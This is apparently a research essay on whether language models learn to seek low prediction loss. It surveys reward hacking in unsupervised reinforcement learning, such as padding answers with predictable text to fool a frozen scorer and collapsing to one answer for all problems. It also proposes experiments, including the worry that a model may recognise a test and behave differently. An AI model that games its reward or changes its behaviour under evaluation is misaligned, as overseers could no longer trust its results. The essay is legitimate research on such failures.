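If a model is rewarded for low total loss, every extra token that isn't certain reduces its reward, so it can gain by stopping early. Ten tokens at 1 bit each have a lower total loss than 300 tokens at 0.1 bits each. Rewarding low average loss instead encourages the model to pad its output with predictable tokens. Adding 300 tokens at 0.1 bits each to a 300-token solution that averages 1 bit per token brings the average down to 0.55, even if the answer is wrong.

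The model with the frozen scorer used this kind of padding. After about a hundred updates, it was adding an extra problem that it had already solved. It was producing text because the scorer could easily predict it, and this hurt its performance on the task.

Zhao and colleagues argue that using the model as its own scorer prevents such exploitation, because the scorer is updated along with the model. But when they first applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model, the model would solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and more often as training continued. To get stable results, they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per problem.

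Later work suggests that such adjustments mostly delay a collapse in performance. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement between its answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the model's starting abilities affected the timing of the collapse more than engineering choices did. They prove that these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps performance when confidence goes with correctness and harms it otherwise. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that entropy minimisation can lead to overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning.

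The early results may look better than the later ones because Agarwal and colleagues used validation results to stop their reinforcement learning runs before any serious decline. Even so, their methods hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with mathematics. On a task of predicting a person's values, tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

### How every problem can get the same answer

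One common reward is a majority vote, in which the program samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. Suppose it samples three answers from a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A sample of the likelier answer earns the reward 84% of the time, and a sample of the other earns it 64% of the time. Training therefore favours the likelier answer, whether or not it is correct, until the model nearly always gives it.

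In extreme cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this happens when training uses many problems. Some weights affect only one problem, while others push all the answers in the same direction, such as toward a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own weights receive about 1/N of the updates, but the shared weights receive updates from every problem. With more problems, each answer takes longer to settle, so a shared preference has more time to grow.

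In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each answer, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. The formula fits an observation by He and colleagues, who found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong consistently with 512 or more.

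Ding also tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Rewarding the model for varying its answers across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to every problem, but did not preserve accuracy.

The vote doesn't reward this uniformity. A model that always gave the same answer to a given problem, but different answers to different problems, would get an equally high reward. So training that rewards predictable output can also produce a kind of predictability that it doesn't reward.

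### Rewarding thoughts that help predict real text

A model can also receive a reward for writing something that lowers later loss without having any incentive to make the text easier. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short thought before predicting a token in an existing document. The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(x_t | x_<t, c) − log p̄(x_t | x_<t)

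where x_t is the real next token, p is the model's prediction after the thought, and p̄ is a prediction without one. Suppose the document contains "17 × 6 =" and then "102", which the model would give a probability of 1/16 without thinking. If it first works out 60 + 42 and then gives "102" a probability of 1/2, the thought earns 3 bits.

The model's output now affects its loss, and reinforcement learning credits the output for that effect. But the thought can't change the document. Averaged over the real next tokens, the two predictions have losses of H + D(p*‖p̄) and H + D(p*‖p), where p* stands for the true probabilities. Subtracting one from the other gives

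average reward = D(p*‖p̄) − D(p*‖p)

The entropy of the text, H, cancels out, so a thought can increase the reward only by making the prediction more accurate than it would have been without the thought.

Suppose that in the two-token example, the language model already gives the eight tokens their correct probabilities after A without using a thought. No thought could then earn an average reward above zero for predicting the second token. As in Oesterheld's toy model, the language model could pass itself useful information but couldn't replace A with B.

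Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one token at random from each document to score. If the model's thoughts had influenced that choice, the model could have had an incentive to pick easy tokens. The reward could also rise if the prediction without a thought got worse. They took that prediction from a slowly updated average of the model's past weights, partly to discourage the model from gaming the comparison.

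This training raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary further training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can usefully lower prediction loss when the text to be predicted is fixed.

### Why preference tuning makes text more predictable

Many assistants have had *preference tuning*, which trains a model to write answers that people rate highly. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared preference-tuned models with their base models in the Llama 2 and OLMo families. Both kinds generated text with top-p sampling at a cutoff of 90%. On their own text, the tuned models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

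On human text, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so. They also predicted human text worse, including conversations with chat assistants, and further training on such text didn't close the gap. The base models' confidence differed much less between their own text and human text than the tuned models' did.

Li and colleagues then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers to a prompt. The answers often contained the same long phrases in the same order, with more varied text between them. The tuned model's answers still shared more long phrases than the base model's when the researchers restricted the base model's sampling to match the variety of short phrases. The shared phrases may work like an outline, since a model that is likely to reach a phrase can prepare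 for it.

These results resemble loss-seeking, but a reward for good answers can produce them even if the reward doesn't depend on predictability. Suppose a model chooses among ten equally likely answers, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. If people prefer one of them and training rewards only their approval, the model will eventually always give that answer, with an entropy of zero.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a reward R and a penalty of strength β, the best tuned model gives an answer a probability proportional to

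q(y) × 2^(R(y)/β)

where q is the original model. If β is 1 and one of the ten answers has a reward 3 points higher than the rest, its probability rises from 10% to 47%, and the entropy falls to 2.7 bits.

The same process can make text less predictable if people prefer less predictable text. In the two-token example, if people liked all documents starting with A equally and disliked those starting with B, tuning would lead the model to write only documents starting with A. This would raise its loss on its own text from 2.77 to 3 bits, whereas a model seeking low loss would write documents starting with B.

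Another reason, which Li and colleagues point out, is that certainty helps a model avoid the incoherent tokens that derail base models. If the chance of such a token at each step falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a 500-token answer's chance of containing none rises from 61% to 95%. A reward for good complete answers therefore favours familiar phrases that the model can continue reliably. Such a reward would favour predictability only where it helps produce a good answer.

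Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for correct mathematics answers became more confident in its answers. If a model gives the correct answer 70% of the time, learning to give it more often lowers entropy from the start. If it begins at 30%, entropy first rises from 0.88 bits to 1 bit, then falls once the model gives the correct answer more than half the time.

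Tuning often also includes training on example answers, which may be more alike than ordinary web pages. If so, a model that learned to imitate them accurately would have lower entropy even without reinforcement learning. Any of these causes could contribute to the lower entropy that Cao and colleagues found in most of the tuned models they tested.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that any agent pursuing long-term goals probably has to make its own future predictable. They support this mainly with reasoning about planning, and they tested only two families of models. Their results show that preference-tuned models write more predictably, but not that the models value predictability itself.

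### Which features of training matter

These methods differ from base-model training in which text the program scores and in whether training rewards the model for choices that make that text easier to predict. Several of them use log loss, as base-model training does.

| Training | What the program scores | Does it reward choosing outputs that make the scored material easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base-model training | Predictions of fixed documents | No |
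| RLP | Predictions of fixed documents after a thought | No, it rewards better prediction |
| Direct entropy minimisation | Certainty at each step of sampled text | No, it treats the sample as fixed |
| Entropy and confidence rewards | The model's own answers | Yes |
| SMiRL | States that follow the agent's actions | Yes |
| Preference tuning | People's ratings of answers | Only where it helps the ratings |

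Training directly rewards a model for seeking low loss only if the model's output can change the data it is scored on and the training procedure reinforces that output for making the data more predictable. Ordinary training on fixed text meets neither condition.

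## How can loss-seeking be tested for directly?

An experimenter can test for loss-seeking directly by giving a model a choice between tokens whose correct probabilities are known, then checking whether it gives more than the correct probability to tokens that lead to easier-to-predict text. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest experiments and proposals either measured some other preference or couldn't separate a model's own tendency from its imitation of people.

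### Choosing between a polite answer and a toxic one

In 2022, two AI safety researchers gave language models more than 1,000 prompts that asked for a random choice between two answers, labeled A and B. In one prompt, A was an insult followed by conspiracy theories, and B was "Hi, I am here to help". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to A and B as the next token. The letters themselves are harmless, so the researchers reasoned that a model that avoided the toxic answer's letter must be basing its choice on the text it would have to write next.

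On average, the base GPT-3 models gave the two letters nearly equal probability. Three of the four versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned models of the time, gave noticeably more probability to the harmless answer. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they were less varied than their number suggests, and the researchers advised readers to assume the error was larger than calculated.

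They later decided that the result didn't show that the model was looking ahead. The toxic answer was already in the prompt beside its letter, so a tuned model might have given that letter less probability because of the words next to it.

Even if the models had preferred one letter because they looked ahead, that would have shown that they avoided toxic text, not high loss. Both answers were in the prompt, so a model could have copied either one with very little loss. A loss-seeking model would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer one letter, and the base models' even split is not evidence against loss-seeking.

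An even split isn't always the correct prediction either. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned versions strongly favored 7. The base versions' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common, as it often is among people. A faithful predictor of human text should also favor 7, so an experimenter can't treat every departure from an even split as steering.

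The two researchers planned a follow-up in which some prompts would lead the model to write out its chosen answer and others would need only the letter. If the model's preference were stronger when it had to write the answer out, nearby words alone would be a poor explanation. The researchers don't appear to have published any results.

An experimenter could adapt this plan to test for loss-seeking by offering the model a choice between writing 200 zeros and writing 200 random digits. But most people would also rather write zeros than invent 200 digits, so a model that only predicts what people would write might show the same preference.

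### A rare token before an easy passage

The same researchers relayed a proposed test for base models. The training data would contain 9,999 ordinary uses of "this" and one use followed by an odd string of symbols and then an endless run of the letter "a". The experimenter prompts the model with "this". The model passes if it writes the most likely English word. It fails if it writes the symbols, because it then seems to be steering toward the run of "a", where prediction is very easy.

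The proposal gives the symbols' frequency as 0.1%, but one in 10,000 is 0.01%. Its pass mark also needs correcting. With plain sampling, a faithful predictor should write the symbols about once in 10,000 attempts, so a single occurrence isn't a failure. With greedy decoding, a model could assign the symbols a probability of 1%, a hundred times too high, and still pass. It would be better to read the probability directly from the model's output and compare it with 0.01%.

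Even that comparison is difficult with real training data. A network may learn very little from one example. The odd string also probably came from a corrupted page, so its correct probability after an ordinary English sentence would be lower than 0.01%. The researchers acknowledged that finding such cases also requires searching an enormous collection of text. An experimenter who writes the training data can avoid all three problems by choosing how often each rare token appears, in what context, and what follows it.

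### Playing against a past self

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives up some reward now and gets more in the next round. A 2023 proposal is to run this test on language models to check whether they are consequence-blind after ordinary pretraining.

The test was designed for learning algorithms, which receive a reward as they play. A finished base model doesn't, so the experimenter has to convey the goal another way. Describing it in a prompt is easy, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The proposal's preferred method is to train the model further with reinforcement learning that counts only the current round's reward. According to the proposal, if the model cooperated anyway, this would be fairly strong evidence that it was malign, and running it afterward would call for extreme caution.

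That conclusion seems too strong. Some of the Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiments cooperated without any pretraining, so the further training alone might produce cooperation. The experimenter would at least have to give an untrained network the same reinforcement learning and compare the two. Cooperation would also show only that the model acted for a later reward in a game, not that it has a drive toward low prediction loss.

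Imitation is a bigger problem. A base model is trained on text about many people who make sacrifices for a later benefit, and it may imitate one of them when it plays. A reader of the proposal objected that nobody could yet separate a model's own behavior from that of a character it was simulating, though behavior that stayed the same across a surprisingly wide range of prompts might be a sign that it was the model's own. Another suggestion was to run the test in a setting so different from the training data that simple imitation wouldn't carry over, perhaps in an invented language, and to confirm that it was different enough.

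*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers one way to confirm this. Its tasks use invented grammatical rules, and it checks whether short word patterns in training text would predict the correct continuations. These patterns mostly would not, and the rules least like English tended to match them least. But the tasks still explain the rules in English, and explaining the prisoner's dilemma in English would again bring in a model's associations with human players.

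The paper that introduced the game is probably in the training data, so a capable model might also recognise the game as a test and behave differently. The proposal therefore suggests disguising the test in a more complicated environment.

### An artificial language with known frequencies

Training a model from scratch on an artificial language would avoid both main problems. The experimenter wouldn't have to communicate a goal, because the question is whether the model has acquired one from prediction alone, and the text would contain no people to imitate. The design below is an illustration, and no one has run it.

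Every document in the language contains several forks. At each fork, one of a few symbols appears with a probability the experimenter chose, followed by a 48-token passage. After a hard symbol, each token in the passage is one of eight, all equally likely. After an easy symbol, the passage repeats one fixed token. After the passage, the document continues the same way whichever symbol appeared.

It is convenient here to measure loss in *nats*, the natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits. Each token of a hard passage costs about 2.08 nats, so an easy symbol saves about 100 nats over the whole passage. Let p be the true probability of an easy symbol, q the probability that the model gives it, and S the expected later loss it saves. The model's preference for easy text is then the number b in

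q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × exp(b × S)

Each nat of loss saved multiplies the odds of the easy symbol by exp(b). A pure predictor has b = 0, whatever the total saving S is. If a pure predictor would give the easy symbol a probability p of 1%, S is 100 nats and b is 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 and the model gives the easy symbol a probability of about 2.7%. The formula resembles the fix that Cao and colleagues proposed for rising entropy.

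One measurement of 2.7% wouldn't be enough, because a model might simply overrate rare symbols. The experimenter would need easy passages of different lengths, always compared with hard passages of the same length. For symbols with a true probability of 1%, the model would give these probabilities:

| Nats saved later | Pure predictor | Predictor that doubles the odds of rare symbols | Loss-seeking model, b = 0.01 |
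|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

Only the loss-seeking model's error grows with the amount of loss saved, so longer passages would make even a very weak preference visible. If the run of "a" in the rare-token test saved 1,000 nats, a model with b = 0.01 would raise the probability of the odd symbols from 0.01% to about 69%.

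The experimenter should also train a second model with the passages swapped, so the symbols that led to easy text now lead to hard text. If the first model favored a symbol for some unrelated reason, the second would probably favor it too. A loss-seeking model would instead favor whichever symbol led to easy text in its own training.

On the training documents, b should end up close to zero. With the numbers above, a b of 0.01 would add about 0.007 nats of loss at every fork, and training would steadily correct it. Measuring b on combinations of symbols that the experimenter left out of training, and on text that the model wrote itself, would be more informative.

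### Errors that could look like loss-seeking

Models trained on languages with known sentence probabilities still get many of those probabilities wrong. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used one GPT-2 network as the source of an artificial language so they could compute the true probability of every sentence. They then trained other networks on a million sentences sampled from it. These networks gave too little probability to new sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and too much to sentences that the researchers had altered by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens.

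Any imperfect network must, on average, underestimate the probabilities of sentences from the language, because the log of its probability minus the log of the true one averages exactly −D over those sentences, where D is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the network's. But LeBrun and colleagues concluded from the pattern across sentences that the networks spread probability too evenly, which would tend to make the text they generate less predictable. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error without removing it.

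In the artificial-language test, such a network might overrate every 1% symbol, as in the middle column of the table. It might also learn easy passages faster than hard ones, which could temporarily affect its predictions of the symbols that lead to them. The experimenter should therefore measure b repeatedly during training. If b shrank toward zero as the network saw more documents, undertraining would be the most likely explanation.

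Krestnikov (2026) ran the closest recent experiment to this design in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training networks from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one generated by a program. A network that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the wrong ones the program could have generated. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of this total.

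The network probably just learned the rule for correct solutions better than it learned arbitrary errors. The result looks like a preference for predictable text because a correct solution can take only one form and a random error could take 12 on average. If those 12 are equally likely, the correct solution saves about 2.5 nats, which would make b about 0.15. But a preference that strong would multiply the odds of a token that saved 100 nats by about two million, and base models show no such effect. The same few tokens also largely settle both whether the solution is correct and which error appears if it isn't, so there is little later text to make easier to predict.

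When the network could instead predict the wrong answer from a digit, the correct solution's share fell to about 43 to 45% in networks with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Predictability clearly affected the result, but Krestnikov couldn't tell whether these networks had shifted toward the wrong answers or had become less confident in the correct one.

The experiment also shows that the choice of measurement can create an apparent preference. If there are 12 equally likely wrong solutions, a perfect predictor gives each about 4% and the correct one 50%, so the correct one is always more probable than any single wrong one. In the 86-million-parameter network, that kind of comparison favored the correct solution in 87% of cases. The artificial language has the same problem, because an easy passage is a single string and a hard passage is one of 8⁴⁸ possible strings. The experimenter must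 therefore compare the probabilities of the symbols at the fork, not those of whole passages. Shorter strings also tend to have higher probability. One of Krestnikov's false rules seemed to have a small advantage mainly because its solutions were about half a token shorter.

Model size affects the test in two ways. A small network makes larger errors of every kind. In one of Krestnikov's checks, networks trained only on correct solutions gave them 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small network may also be unable to predict which symbols lead to easy text, in which case b would be zero even if a larger network of the same design would steer toward it.

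In unfamiliar contexts, the experimenter has to calculate the correct prediction separately. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on synthetic text, with a freshly generated language for every training sequence. The best predictor weights each possible language by how well it explains the text so far, then averages their predictions. Suppose two languages explain the text equally well, and an easy symbol has a probability of 1% in one and 3% in the other. The correct prediction is 2%. If the symbol saved 100 nats, an experimenter who knew that the text came from the first language, and so expected 1%, would wrongly calculate a b of 0.007 for a model that correctly predicted 2%.

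Finally, a model might give its best predictions while it reads documents and steer only when it recognises that it is writing the text. The experimenter should measure b in both situations, but a network trained only on artificial symbols has never read about language models, so it couldn't use a description to tell the two situations apart. A result of zero in such a network would therefore be weak evidence about a large base model that has read about its own training.

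To test such a model, an experimenter could mix the artificial language into ordinary web text during training, then begin some test documents with a true statement that the model is generating the text that follows. This would make imitation a possible explanation again, because the statement might lead the model to write as it expects an AI to write. As a partial check, other documents could say that a different language model is writing. The model might imitate an AI after either statement, but if it were trying to lower its own later loss, it would have more reason to steer the text when told that it was the one writing.

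### Measures of goal-directedness

Several groups have proposed general measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, a mouse that can go left or right goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal has a loss of 0.50 nats and a random guess has a loss of 0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69.

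For a single choice, their goal-based prediction multiplies the odds of each option by an exponential of its expected benefit, much as the formula for b does, but it starts from equal odds. In the earlier two-token example, an honest model gives A 60% because 60% of documents start with A, yet it would score 0.02 with low loss as the supposed goal. If 90% of documents started with A, it would score 0.37. It gets these scores even though A is the harder branch, because the measure gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for pursuing it. Measuring b from the true frequencies gives an honest model zero whether 60% or 90% of documents start with A.

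MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A base model reading fixed documents would therefore score zero, whatever it would do when running on its own text. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem using the example of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a score of zero doesn't show what the mouse is after.

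They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the same behavior fits many slightly different goals. For example, a model that favored the easy passages in the artificial language might be seeking low loss, or it might favor repetition. The experimenter could test these explanations by adding passages that count through a fixed sequence of 48 different tokens, which are just as predictable as the repeated ones but contain no repetition. No set of comparisons could exclude every alternative goal, but b still has a definite meaning for the passages tested.

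Capability is another complication. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use of one's abilities toward a given goal:

(actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the system's abilities − random score)

Researchers tested eight tuned models on tasks such as building the tallest tower from blocks whose heights the models had to measure. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. The researchers assigned the goals, so the results don't show whether prediction training creates one. One of their alternative metrics counted how many measurements a model took, but a model stuck repeating the same action would look persistent. A test for loss-seeking could have the same problem.

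The artificial-language test would also need a separate check of whether a model with b near zero could tell which symbols led to easy text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might do this. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a tuned OpenAI model, navigate small grids to a goal square, and they trained simple programs to read its position, the goal's location and its planned moves from its internal activity. The same method could be used to look for a model's estimate of later loss at each fork. Finding one wouldn't prove that the model was loss-seeking, since an estimate of what comes next also helps with honest prediction.

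Arghal and colleagues' model also picked up a key in 17% of the runs where no door needed one, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids were toward the key. The model had probably just learned that keys tend to matter in such puzzles, but an observer might have concluded that it wanted keys.

A stricter test would check whether the behavior stops when it no longer serves the supposed goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which looks for an internal state behind goal pursuit in models that write code, cites an older account on which an agent should keep a goal while pursuing it and drop it once it is achieved or impossible. In the artificial language, some training documents could begin with a marker after which every symbol leads to a passage that is equally easy to predict. After that marker, a loss-seeking model would stop preferring certain symbols, because no choice would lead to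 lower loss. A model that had merely acquired a habit of writing those symbols might keep preferring them.
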